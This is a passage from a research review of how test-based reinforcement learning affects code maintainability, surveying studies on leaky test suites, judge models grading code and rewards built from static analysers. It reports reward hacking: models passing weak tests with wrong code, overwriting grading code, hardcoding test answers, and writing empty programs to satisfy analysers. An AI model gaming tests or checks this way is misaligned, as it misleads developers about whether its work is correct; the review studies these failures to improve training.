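| (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | −5 | (4.32, −5) | −0.68 |

x cannot exceed 4.32, however much design the model gives up. The harm therefore depends on how far y can fall. If the minimum y is 0, optimising for tests makes the outcome worse from the first starting point and slightly better from the second.

Neth objects that the theorem guarantees harm only if the floors are low, and that compactness rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Code seems likely to have a floor, because a model that can no longer follow its own program will start to fail the tests. Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute starts above its floor and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting point. Under this condition,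 optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than at the start.

For a coding model, Actual Balance would mean that the worst-designed code is worse overall than what the model wrote before training, however many tests it now passes. This is doubtful for a model that initially solves one problem in ten, because awkward code that works is usually worth more than tidy code that doesn't. It is more plausible for a model that already passes most tests. The results also concern the long run and give no rate, while real training stops after a limited number of steps.

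Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat a trained model as if it divided a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, which avoids having to analyse the long run. This division depends partly on the reward, with weight λ, and partly on what the developers want, with weight 1 − λ. They prove that a quality outside the evaluation never gets more effort than it should, and usually gets less.

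The resulting loss can be small. Suppose correctness and design are equally valuable, only correctness earns a reward, λ is 0.5, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The model then spends 80% of its effort on correctness and 20% on design. An even split would be best, but the total value is only about 5% below the maximum.

All these models assume that correctness and design compete. In Wang and Huang's version, each quality depends only on the effort spent on it, so better design can never help a program pass. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists call two tasks substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. Programmers often organise code because doing so helps them get it right. That effort has little chance to help in a 17-line patch, the typical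 size in METR's and Pan and colleagues' studies. But in a task that takes an agent hundreds of edits, good design could easily raise the chance of passing, and training on tests would then encourage it.

To fix this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest changing the reward over time so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. Once a model passes nearly all its tests, this would mean moving some of the reward to design. Neth points out that this approach assumes one can measure the omitted attributes, but people use a proxy because those attributes are hard to measure.

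### Exploitation

METR's reviews showed that ordinary test suites let some faulty code through. Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (July 2026) tested what happens when a model trains on such a suite. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main analysis before seeing the results.

Zhang's experiment used MBPP, a collection of simple Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained two versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 problems. One version was rewarded when its programs passed the original tests, and the other when its programs passed the extra tests. Everything else was the same, and Zhang trained each version five times, for 400 steps each time. Zhang then scored both versions on 292 other problems, using extra tests of the same kind.

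The version trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more reward during training than the other version. On the new problems, it scored only 0.20 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher. Zhang had decided beforehand that a shortfall of less than 1.5 points would count as small.

The original tests rewarded a lot of wrong code. During training, 2,821 programs earned a reward although they failed the extra tests. Zhang checked them all and found that 48% were definitely wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). Most of the others failed for reasons such as faults in the extra tests. This check was not preregistered, but two other small models also produced large shares of wrong code (45% and 63%).

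The share of rewarded programs that were wrong stayed flat, even when Zhang extended the training to 800 steps. It should have grown if the model had been learning to exploit the weak tests. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake, so Zhang concludes that the tests let through errors the model already made and that training did not teach it new ones.

Zhang's explanation comes from the GRPO formula. When correct and incorrect programs in the same group both pass the tests, they get the same advantage, so the model doesn't learn to prefer the correct one. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program had failed the extra tests, and all the positive reinforcement went to those programs. The experiment therefore illustrates indifference at least as well as exploitation, because training gave equal credit to programs that differed in a way the tests didn't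 detect. Programs that differ only in design would also get equal credit, since the tests don't detect that difference either.

The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and worked on short problems, so the results may not apply to a large agent with tools. Zhang cites other experiments in which models overwrote the code that graded them or wrote the answers to known tests directly into their programs. Hardcoded answers would also be poor design, since they leave a maintainer with branches that serve no purpose outside the tests.

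Random grading errors can do little damage. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a larger model on MBPP while reversing every pass and failure in randomly chosen groups of answers. With 20% of the groups reversed, the model scored within 1 point of one trained without errors, although the uncertainty allows for a loss of nearly 3 points. Reversing a group changes the sign of every advantage in that group. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times its normal value, so reversing 20% of the groups reduces it to 60% of its normal size but doesn't change its sign.

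More training on the same tests would give a model no information about which passing program is easier to change. Random errors in the reward vary between attempts and tend to average out, but a test that doesn't measure design leaves it out every time.

### Tasks that end when the tests pass

In SWE-bench-style training, each task ends once the tests have run, and the next one starts from a fresh copy of a project that people wrote. The reward therefore does not reflect whether the model's patch would have made later changes harder.

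To extend the earlier invented example, suppose the organised program passes 90% of the time and leaves an 80% chance of success on the next change, while the quick program passes 93% of the time and leaves a 70% chance. The quick program earns a higher expected reward on the first task alone, 0.93 to 0.90, but the organised program earns more over both tasks, 1.70 to 1.63. Developers could therefore encourage good design with tests alone, as long as the model was also rewarded for later changes to its own code.

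Within a single task, an agent may already have to revise its own code several times before submitting it. This should discourage it from writing code too tangled to fix later in the task, but would do little to prevent problems that appear only when requirements change.

A reward that covers several successive changes would give credit for good design only to the extent that poor design makes later changes more likely to fail. Existing experiments on agents largely did not test this. If that effect is small, the agent would mainly learn to leave fewer faults.

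### Whether training is the cause

Even if tests give no credit for design, training a model to pass them may not have made its design worse. Showing that it has would require comparing the design of the same model's code before and after training with tests as the only reward. The closest available comparison is for speed, which ordinary tests also don't measure unless a program exceeds a time limit.

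Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, trained the model Qwen3-32B on 1,413 programming tasks. Each came with a slow baseline program and a fast one by an expert. In one version of the training, the reward depended only on correctness. In another, a correct program earned at least 0.15, and more if it closed part of the gap between the baseline and the expert's program. A correct program that closed half the gap earned 0.66, for example. These are the results on 306 new tasks:

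| Training | Correct | Correct and faster than the baseline | Share of correct programs no faster than the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 8.2% | 26.5% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 36.6% |
| Correctness and speed | 54.6% | 46.4% | 15.0% |

The two trained models solved similar numbers of tasks, but the one trained only for correctness wrote slow programs more than twice as often. The speed reward may not explain the whole difference, because the speed version also gave partial credit to failed programs that compiled or ran. Without the partial credit, the share of slow programs was still only 21.5%, though the model solved fewer tasks. Jing and colleagues ran each version once, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training.

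The change from before to after training is much less informative. The share of correct programs that were slow rose from 26.5% to 36.6%, but the untrained model had solved only 34 tasks, 9 of them with slow programs, so a rise of 10 points could easily be chance. The trained model also solved many tasks that the untrained one could not, and it may be harder to beat the baseline on those. The share of all tasks with a correct and fast solution almost quadrupled under correctness-only training. The trained model's programs were slower than they could have been if it had also learned to write for speed, but there is little sign that training made it worse at writing fast programs.

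A search found no similar before-and-after measurement of code design. Robeyns and Aitchison compare models trained with and without a reward for code quality, which shows whether the extra reward helps but not how training on tests changed the original model. A suitable experiment would take tasks that a model can solve both before and after test-only training and have developers compare the two solutions without knowing which is which.

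The links in the argument therefore have quite different support:

| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| Programs that pass the same tests get equal credit | Follows from the formula |
| Training gives equal credit to correct and incorrect programs that pass | Measured in small models |
| Correctness-only training produces slower programs than training that also rewards speed | Measured, with one run of each |
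| Good design lowers the chance of passing | Inferred, and may be false for large tasks |
| Training on tests makes design worse than it was before | Inferred |
| Rewards that cover later changes would improve design | Inferred |

Several other causes could explain why models write code that maintainers dislike. One is the code they learned from before reinforcement learning. Kadam cites an early study of ChatGPT that found style or maintainability issues in 1,930 of 4,066 solutions, well before training on tests became widespread. Static analysers counted these issues, so many may have been minor. Still, a problem that was already common can't be entirely due to a later training method. Zhang's finding that the untrained model already made the same mistakes fits this explanation.

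Another possible cause is a bias towards length. Before training on tests became common, developers relied heavily on human preferences between answers, and Kadam cites research showing that much of the improvement in reward came from longer responses. GRPO can add another bias because, in the form Robeyns and Aitchison give, it divides each answer's effect by its length in tokens, the word fragments a model writes. A failed answer of 1,000 tokens is therefore penalised a tenth as much per token as a failed answer of 100. Because this bias comes from the training method, it would occur even with perfect tests. Kadam notes that nobody has studied either bias directly for code quality, and a long answer may contain a lot of reasoning and very little code.

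The instructions could also be a cause, since a model given only a bug description isn't told what the maintainers want. The evidence conflicts. Kadam found that asking for good quality in a single prompt increased the number of maintainability issues for every model tested and barely changed complexity. But in SlopCodeBench, the prompt that listed specific faults made the code much less eroded. General requests for quality may do little unless the prompt also lists what to avoid.

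The SlopCodeBench result is also evidence against lack of skill as the explanation, at least for faults such as oversized functions. Predicting which parts of a program are likely to change is harder, and models may not be good at it yet. Kadam's finding that measured maintainability rises with capability is consistent with this lack of skill. It also seems to count against the displacement argument, since if that argument were right, models trained more heavily on tests should produce worse designs. But the more capable models also differ in size, training data and sometimes rewards for style, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training on tests.

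## How models grade code, and where they differ from developers

The fifth premise is that judge models share the bias of tests and linters, so adding their grades to the reward would achieve little. The strongest version is that models rate error-free code above code that is easy to change.

A model may have to decide whether a program is correct, compare the quality of two versions, or grade a whole codebase. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, a model could find every bug in a program but be unable to predict which of two working versions a maintainer would rather work on.

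### Deciding whether a program is correct

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether programs met their written requirements. The models could not run the code. Each of more than 700 tasks came with a correct program and a buggy one. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for a corrected program as well. These are the shares of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval:

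| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

The longest prompt made GPT-4o reject almost three quarters of the correct programs, while the share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero. Using those verdicts as a reward would penalise most of the correct solutions. On MBPP, the simple Python problems from Zhang's experiment, all five models rejected correct programs even more often. But MBPP's descriptions are brief, so some of those rejections may come from a reasonable reading of the task.

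Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for wrongly rejecting code. In nearly half, the model claimed that the logic was faulty, often without any example that could prove it. In another 39%, the model claimed there was a boundary error, misread the requirement or added one that was not there. Few explanations mentioned style or readability. The models seem to focus on bugs, but the prompts asked only whether the code met its requirement, so the explanations are a poor guide to how the same models would judge its design.

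Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, describes the opposite mistake. Fetanat repeated an earlier evaluation of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and two further-trained versions of it. In the original run, under 1% of the answers from all three were invalid Python. In the repeat, the base model behaved as before, but 63% and 67% of the two trained versions' answers could not run. Most of these broken answers had an extra closing bracket, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`. The cause is unknown, but it may be how the software loaded the trained versions.

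A larger model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, judged the answers by reading them. Its score is the estimated chance that it approves at least one of 32 attempts at a problem, and for the worse-affected version this fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%. The small drop understates how much the judge reacted, because a judge that approved half of all attempts at random would score almost 100%. The published figures imply that the judge approved about 84% of the base model's individual attempts and 68% of the worse-affected version's.

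Still, the judge approved 61% of the answers that could not run. It had a reference solution to compare them with, and may have overlooked a stray bracket because the rest of the answer looked right, as a human reader might. Whatever the reason, this approval rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that models strongly favor error-free programs. All the judges in both studies are more than a year old, and newer models may make fewer mistakes of either kind.

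### Comparing two versions for quality

Refactorings offer a simple way to test judgements of design, because the code should behave the same before and after. *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning* (Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues, 2026) used 146 refactorings from open-source Java projects. In 84, a developer had moved part of a function into a new function, and in the other 62, a developer had renamed a variable. GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout had to choose which version was easier to understand, maintain and extend. GPT-5 mini chose the refactored version in 91.8% of cases and Llama 4 Scout in 82.9%.

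Amorim and colleagues count each of these choices as agreement with human reviewers. If they are right, judge models are fairly good at recognising better-organised code, which would be strong evidence against the premise. But the refactored version always came second in the prompt, so a model that always picked the second version would have scored 100%. The sample also contained no pairs in which the original was supposed to be better. The researchers selected pairs on which two reviewers had agreed that the refactoring was correct, but not necessarily that it improved the code.

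The two models' choices are only weakly related, which is further evidence that the percentages provide little information. The paper reports their agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, but the kappa calculated from its own counts is about 0.1. Both models chose the refactored version so often that they would have agreed on most pairs even if they had answered independently.

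Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, controlled for order. Their method, TRACE, compares judge models with choices that developers made while working. The study uses about 500 choices from each of three settings:

- In code completion, an editor offered two ways to fill a gap in the developer's file, and the developer inserted one.
- In chat, the developer asked a question and chose between two replies that contained code.
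- In instructed editing, the developer highlighted some code, described a change and chose between two edits.

The 13 judges comprised seven general-purpose models, four models that their makers had trained for judging, and two small reward models. Each general-purpose or specialised judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The headline result is that the best judges matched developers' choices 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance. This counts only the pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict both times. The published figures also imply how often that happened:

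| Setting | Best judge | Match with developers when the verdict was stable | Share of pairs with a stable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 82% |
| Editing | Skywork Critic | 56.1% | 57% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 | 67.4% | 36% |

The model with the nominally highest score in chat gave stable verdicts, meaning the same verdict in both reply orders, on fewer than half the pairs. Coin tosses would be stable on half, so its verdicts depended heavily on which reply came first. GPT-5 mini would be a better choice in practice, since it matched developers 65.6% of the time and gave stable verdicts on 88% of the chat pairs. The two reward models score each answer separately, so order cannot affect them, but one performed at about chance in every setting and the other did so in two of the three.

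### Which qualities judges and developers weigh differently

To explain the disagreements, Mittal and colleagues first compiled a list of qualities that might matter. GPT-4o read samples of the pairs and proposed differences between the answers, while three engineers wrote down why they preferred one answer to the other. A model merged these into ten criteria for each setting. GPT-5.1 then marked which answer in every pair was better on each criterion, or marked a tie.

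The last step was logistic regression, which estimates how much each criterion affects a choice. Suppose two answers tie on everything except clarity, which has a weight of β. The estimated chance of choosing the clearer answer is:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β))

In code completion, GPT-5's measured weight for clarity was 0.5 lower than the developers'. If the developers' weight were a hypothetical 0.8, they would choose the clearer answer 69% of the time, while GPT-5, with a weight of 0.3, would choose it 57% of the time.

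Across the three settings, judges as a group differed significantly from developers on 8 of the 30 criteria. The paper concentrates on these:

| Setting | Judges give more weight to | Judges give less weight to |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Whether the code matches the expected behaviour and logic | Explicitness and clarity |
| Chat | Detailed explanations of the code | Solutions adapted to the particular problem |
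| Editing | | Explicitness and clarity |

The completion results are the best direct evidence for the premise, because they show judges favouring working logic where developers favour clarity. In one example, a program had to work out, for each day, how long a share price had been at or below that day's level. One completion set the first day's answer explicitly and started its loop on the second day, while the other handled every day in the same loop. The developer chose the explicit version, but five of the eight judges with stable verdicts chose the single loop. Many programmers would also choose the single loop, because a loop without a special case is often easier to change.

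Clarity is also only part of maintainability. The paper's example of clarity is writing `user_count = len(users)` instead of `uc = len(u)`, which is a difference in naming. Three other criteria are closer to design: flexibility in completion, modularity in chat and modularity in editing. On these criteria, individual judges differed significantly from developers in four comparisons, and in all four the judge gave design more weight. Two of the comparisons involved Skywork Critic, one involved OpenAI's o3-mini and one involved a reward model.

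Some of these differences may be due to chance. Mittal and colleagues made 390 comparisons, across 13 judges and 30 criteria, and found 35 that were significant at the 95% level, where chance alone would produce about 20. Each comparison also treats the developers' weight as exact, although it was estimated from only about 500 choices. If chance made developers seem to value clarity more than they do, every judge would appear to undervalue it.

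The developers were also choosing code for immediate use. Two completions typically differed by five lines, which leaves little room for differences in design, and nobody recorded whether the chosen code proved easier to change. A developer in a hurry might prefer a plain solution to a modular one and regret it a year later. The judges' preferences on modularity may therefore have been closer to what a maintainer would want.

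### Self-preference

A judge model may also favour code that resembles its own. Fetanat cites a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which found that language models acting as evaluators recognise and favour their own output.

None of the code studies described here measured this preference, but if it extends to code, it would matter a great deal in training. Suppose a model habitually copies a constant into every function that needs it. If a judge from the same family gives such code higher grades, training will reinforce the habit, and the rising reward will look like improvement. A judge from another company would reduce this risk only if it had different habits.

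### Scoring one program for quality

A comparison tells developers which of two programs is better but not whether either is good. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, tested whether judge models could place a program on a fixed scale. The scale runs according to the work that the program still needs:

| Score | Meaning |
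|---|---|
| 5 | Ready to use |
| 4 | Works, but needs minor tidying |
| 3 | Works, but needs major restructuring |
| 2 | Faulty, needs a minor repair |
| 1 | Faulty, needs a major repair |
| 0 | Not worth repairing |

The researchers started with good programs and had language models damage them according to written rules. For a score of 4, a model might replace descriptive names with single letters. For a 3, it might merge several short functions into a long one or duplicate a block of code. For a 0, the researchers paired a program with an unrelated task. Tests confirmed which programs worked, and an experienced programmer checked the scores. The finished benchmark contains 1,962 programs, averaging 58 lines.

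The study scores answers to yes-or-no questions with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). When the question is whether a working program is well written, TP is the number of good programs the judge calls good, and TN is the number of flawed programs it calls flawed. FP is the number of flawed programs it calls good, and FN is the number of good programs it calls flawed.

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

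MCC is more informative than accuracy here because a judge can be right about most programs without being able to tell good ones from flawed ones. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, or 100%, and guessing gives 0. Suppose there are 100 good programs and 200 flawed ones. A judge that calls 40 of the good programs and 60 of the flawed ones good is right about 60% of the programs, and its MCC is (40 × 140 − 60 × 60) ÷ 20,000 = 10%. A judge that calls every program flawed is right about 67% of them, but its MCC is 0 by convention.

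Wang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges, and compared them with three rule-based metrics:

| Question | Judge models | Rule-based metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Is the program worth repairing at all? | Mostly above 75% | Below 51% |
| Does it work? | 35–40% with a single prompt | Lower |
| If it works, is it well written? | 5–15% | 25–33% |
| Does it need major changes, not minor ones? | Below 10% | Near zero |

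The judges got about a fifth better at determining whether a program works when they could use tools and run the code. They did far worse at judging quality. An MCC of 10% corresponds to the invented example above, in which the judge approves 40% of the good programs and 30% of the flawed ones.

The rule-based metrics look better on quality, but the comparison favours them. They measure how closely a program resembles a reference solution, and the researchers made the flawed programs by altering either that reference or rewritten versions of it. A program that differs more from the reference has therefore probably been damaged more. The judges had no reference to compare with. As a training reward, a similarity metric would encourage copying the reference and penalise a better design that looked different. These metrics are also not linters, so the result is no reason to expect conventional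 static analysis to outperform a judge model.

The judges' low scores may partly reflect harsh grading. Their average grades were 20% to 53% below the correct average, and a judge seems to get credit for recognising a good program only if it awards a 5. A judge that ranked all 100 good programs above all 200 flawed ones, but gave a 5 to only five of the good ones, would have an MCC of 18% despite its perfect ranking.

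Harshness of this kind would do little harm in training with GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. The judge still needs to rank working programs by quality, and the study doesn't report separately how well it does this. The study's rank correlations, between 33% and 49% for programs with scores from 1 to 5, mix judgements of quality with judgements of whether the program works.

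### Grading a whole codebase

Many design faults are visible only across files. A judge that reads one function of the billing program cannot detect that eight others contain the same tax rate. The programs in the studies above are far smaller than a codebase. Half of the files in TRACE's editing tasks had 136 lines or fewer.

*A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) describes one of the closest attempts at grading on this scale, a system for reviewing code in large industrial projects. Its developers fine-tuned Llama models so that their reviews would fit the codebase and the preferences of the engineers who work on it. They hope that such systems can evaluate the quality of whole codebases and relieve senior engineers of some reviewing. It remains unclear how closely a grade for an entire codebase would match its engineers' opinions.

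A brief search of papers and forum posts found no study that compares models' grades for whole codebases with developers' opinions. One may exist, but it would be hard to carry out. Few people know several large codebases well enough to compare them, and those who do have usually worked on them and may not be impartial. The expert ratings that Borg and colleagues used to test code metrics cover only single Java files.

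A codebase grade would also be a problem as a reward because the effect of a single change could easily be smaller than the judge's own inconsistency. In SWE-Maintain, a typical change affects only about 1% of a project's lines. When Wang and colleagues had judges score the same programs five times, agreement between runs was 0.87 (where 1 is perfect) for a judge that used a single prompt, but only 0.52 for an agent that planned its work and used tools, as a judge of a large codebase probably would. Grading the patch, with the rest of the project available for reference, seems more practical.

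### Whether judges put correctness before design

None of these studies asked judge models and developers to choose between a well-organised program with a small bug and a tangled program that works, so the claim that models value error-free code above easily changed design has not been tested directly. The evidence supports the narrower claim that judge models comparing short completions give more weight to working logic than developers do, and less to clear naming and explicit steps. On editing tasks, judges also gave less weight to clarity than developers did, but no judge gave significantly more weight to correctness.

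A separate finding is that judges detect faults in behaviour more reliably than faults in quality. This doesn't show what they value, since someone who can spot a spelling mistake but not a weak argument may still care more about the argument. The pattern could have several other explanations.

One possible reason for the difference is the wording of the prompt. In completion and chat, TRACE told judges to consider "relevance, accuracy, and style", and in editing it gave no criteria. None of its prompts mentioned later changes to the code. Wang and colleagues used a scale that placed every working program above every faulty one, so a judge that followed it had to put correctness first. When Amorim and colleagues asked which version was easier to maintain and extend, the models usually chose the refactored one, although the order in which the versions were shown may be partly responsible.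 In Jin and Chen's study, changing only the wording almost tripled GPT-4o's rate of mistaken rejections, so wording could plausibly also change how models balance correctness and design.

Judges also have less information than the people they are compared with. A developer who accepts a completion knows the project, the team's conventions and probably what comes next, while TRACE's judges had only the surrounding file, which was sometimes too long for some of them. Counting unstable verdicts as wrong, Atla Selene 1 was right on 47% of the completions that fitted and 18% of those that did not. But most of the affected judges still did worse than the best ones when everything fitted. Amorim and colleagues attribute 13 of the 33 disagreements in their study to missing context, such as data that a new function shared with the rest of its class. Missing context is a less convincing explanation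 when judges give too little weight to choosing `user_count` over `uc`, since anyone can see which name is clearer without it.

Developers also disagree with one another. Mittal and colleagues had other people judge 30 pairs from each setting, and the majority matched the original developer's choice on 25 pairs in completion, 20 in editing and 21 in chat. The samples are small, so each agreement rate is uncertain by 13 to 17 percentage points. In editing and chat, it isn't clear that people predicted a developer's choice any better than the best model judges did.

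Disagreement among developers may explain why judges appeared to give too much weight to working logic and modularity, but not why they gave too little to clarity. If developers' choices are partly random, logistic regression will underestimate how much they care about every criterion, and judges with more consistent choices will seem to overvalue things. The same randomness would make developers appear to care less about clarity than they do, so it cannot explain why judges gave clarity even less weight.

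The explanation that bears most directly on training is that bugs are easier to see than design faults. A single input can demonstrate a bug. To notice what is wrong with the model's version of the `LOG_WARNING` code, a judge has to imagine that someone will later send warnings to a file. The judges received only the task and the program. The two programmers who checked a sample of the scores for Wang and colleagues did not have to imagine later changes, because they had each program's undamaged original and a list of the rules that a model had used to damage it. They reached almost perfect agreement.

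Researchers could test whether a judge model misses design faults or gives them less weight than developers do. They could tell it about the likely future change, or name the fault to look for, and then ask again. If its verdict moved towards the developers', it had missed the fault, but if the verdict stayed the same, it would seem to give design less weight. FrontierCode already relies on a judge model being able to spot faults when told what to look for, since its judge checks patches against criteria that maintainers wrote for each task.

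## Writing maintainability into the training reward

If a reward for passing tests neglects maintainability, developers have to reward something else as well. There are five main candidates:

| Addition to the test reward | What it measures | How a model could game it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyser score | Faults that the tool has rules for | Writing trivial code, or following the rules without improving the design | Under a second of computing per solution |
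| Reward model | Similarity to code that people preferred | Repeating features that the reward model overrates | One pass through a model per solution |
| Rubric and judge model | Criteria written for the task | Writing code that looks as if it meets the criteria | About half a cent per solution, plus 25 cents per task |
| Resemblance to human code | Whether a person might have written it | Copying superficial habits | One pass through a second model, which also needs continual retraining |
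| Success of later changes | How well an agent can modify the code | Building likely future features early | Several more agent runs per solution |

### Rewarding a clean analyser report

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, combine tests with a static analyser. Their method, REAL, uses this reward:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

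Quality is 1 if the analyser reports no issues and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets the balance. The paper's overview describes a simple average, which means α = 0.5. A program that cannot run gets −1.

For maintainability, the analyser is the type checker MyPy, set to report missing type declarations as well as mismatches. Yao and colleagues trained models on 2,038 problems from the APPS collection and tested them on 519 others, a set they call APPS+. These are the results for the largest model, with 7 billion parameters:

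| Training | Passes all tests | MyPy reports nothing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| None, but the prompt asks for maintainable code | 56.5% | 23.1% | 16.0% |
| Imitating clean solutions | 52.6% | 86.9% | 46.6% |
| Reward for tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Reward for quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| REAL | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Adding MyPy to the reward did not reduce this model's correctness. But MyPy also measured the quality of the resulting code, so a high quality score is unsurprising. Many programs probably failed the check at first only because they declared no types, as is common in contest code. Adding the declarations would satisfy MyPy without changing the design.

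The tests-only row is also relevant to the fourth premise, because it compares the same model before and after training on tests. The share of programs that satisfied MyPy hardly changed, but security on 85 database tasks got much worse. The share of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs with no detected vulnerability fell from 88% to 6% after training on tests alone, and it also fell steeply in two smaller models. A program that pastes a user's text straight into a database command returns the right records in a test, but an attacker can use it to run other commands. Training on tests can therefore severely damage a quality the tests don't cover, although this result concerns security rather than maintainability.

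Rewarding quality alone can also teach a model to write programs that satisfy the analyser but don't work. In early experiments on a security dataset, Yao and colleagues found that the model learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments, which left the analyser no faults to find. The smallest model had a similar problem on APPS+. MyPy found nothing wrong with 99.8% of its programs, but only 4.4% were correct, down from 19.7% before training. A drop this large is not inevitable, since the two larger models lost only about 3 percentage points of correctness.

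Robeyns and Aitchison use a broader analyser that combines Pylint, MyPy and other tools with checks of their own. Each issue adds to a total, W, according to its severity: 0.5 for an informational issue, 1 for low severity, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. The quality score and the reward are:

quality = 1 ÷ (1 + W)

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × share of tests passed + 0.5 × quality

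The format score checks that the answer contains one properly marked block of code. Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models on 200 generated Python problems, with and without the quality reward:

| Model | Quality without → with | Share of tests passed without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

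OLMo passed fewer tests, although they conclude that quality improved without any loss of correctness. The change still raised its reward under the formula, because the 0.088 drop in tests subtracted 0.3 × 0.088 = 0.026, while the 0.073 gain in quality added 0.5 × 0.073 = 0.037.

To check that the models were not just gaming the analyser, Robeyns and Aitchison showed human annotators unlabelled pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models, in random order. The annotators preferred the solution from the model trained for quality in 78.6% of 159 pairs (95% interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is better evidence than an analyser's score, but the annotators only had to click on the snippet that seemed of higher quality. They judged how the code looked and never had to change it. The preferred model also passed more tests, and some annotators may have noticed that its solutions worked.

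In one published pair that illustrates the difference, the code from the model trained for quality leaves out an unused import, declares its types and immediately returns 0 if the input is empty. The first two are small improvements of the kind linters check for. The third could hide missing data from a maintainer, like the average-price function that returns 0 for an empty list.

### Why the tests should come first

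Under Robeyns and Aitchison's formula, a program that has no issues but fails every test receives a reward of 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.7. A program that passes every test but has one medium and one informational issue has W = 3, so its quality score is 0.25 and its reward is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.125 = 0.625. If a GRPO group contained only these two programs, training would encourage the failing program and discourage the working one.

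A working program earns more than a clean program that fails only if W is below 1.5, so a single medium issue is enough to make the failing program earn more. REAL's simple average has a milder version of this problem, since a clean program that runs but fails every test earns 0.5, the same as a working program with one issue.

The remedy is to use the tests as a gate, so that a program gets nothing unless it passes all of them. Masud and colleagues recommend a correctness filter of this kind for code generation. They give the example of Posterior-GRPO, which rewards the quality of a model's reasoning only when the resulting code works. Multiplying the quality score by the share of tests passed may look like a gentler gate, but it can bring the problem back:

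| Program | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with gate | Share of tests passed × quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes no tests, no issues | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes 9 of 10 tests, no issues | 0.97 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Passes all tests, W = 3 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Passes all tests, no issues | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the gate ranks both working programs above both faulty ones. But it gives a program that almost passes the tests no more reward than an empty file. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from it.

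Analyser scores may be useful in that situation. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained DiffuCoder, a model that writes a program by repeatedly refining a whole draft. With Pylint's score as the only reward, the model solved 67.1% of HumanEval, compared with 53.9% when the reward came from tests, so it evidently did not learn to write empty programs. But it reached 65.2% with a reward that checked only whether the answer contained extractable code, so Pylint's rules may account for very little of the gain. On the harder LiveCodeBench problems, Pylint's advantage over tests was only 0.6 points. All these scores measure correctness, not whether the code was easier to change.

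A gate is also limited by its tests. If they accept a wrong program, that program can receive the full quality reward, and a short program that omits a difficult case may well have fewer issues than a correct one.

### Whether the improvement shows up on other measures

Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models with GRPO, rewarding a program only if it passed its tests and the analysers found nothing wrong. Kadam then took measurements that were not part of the reward, including cognitive complexity and a judge model's score.

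The comparison also includes a cheaper alternative to training, best-of-four sampling. The original model writes four programs, software discards those that fail the example tests in the prompt, and an analyser picks the one with the fewest findings. Kadam used the same selection with the trained model, so the last two columns differ only in the training:

| Gemma 4 31B | One attempt | Best of four | Trained, best of four |
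|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 26.5 | 19.2 | 12.9 |
| Cognitive complexity per function | 9.8 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
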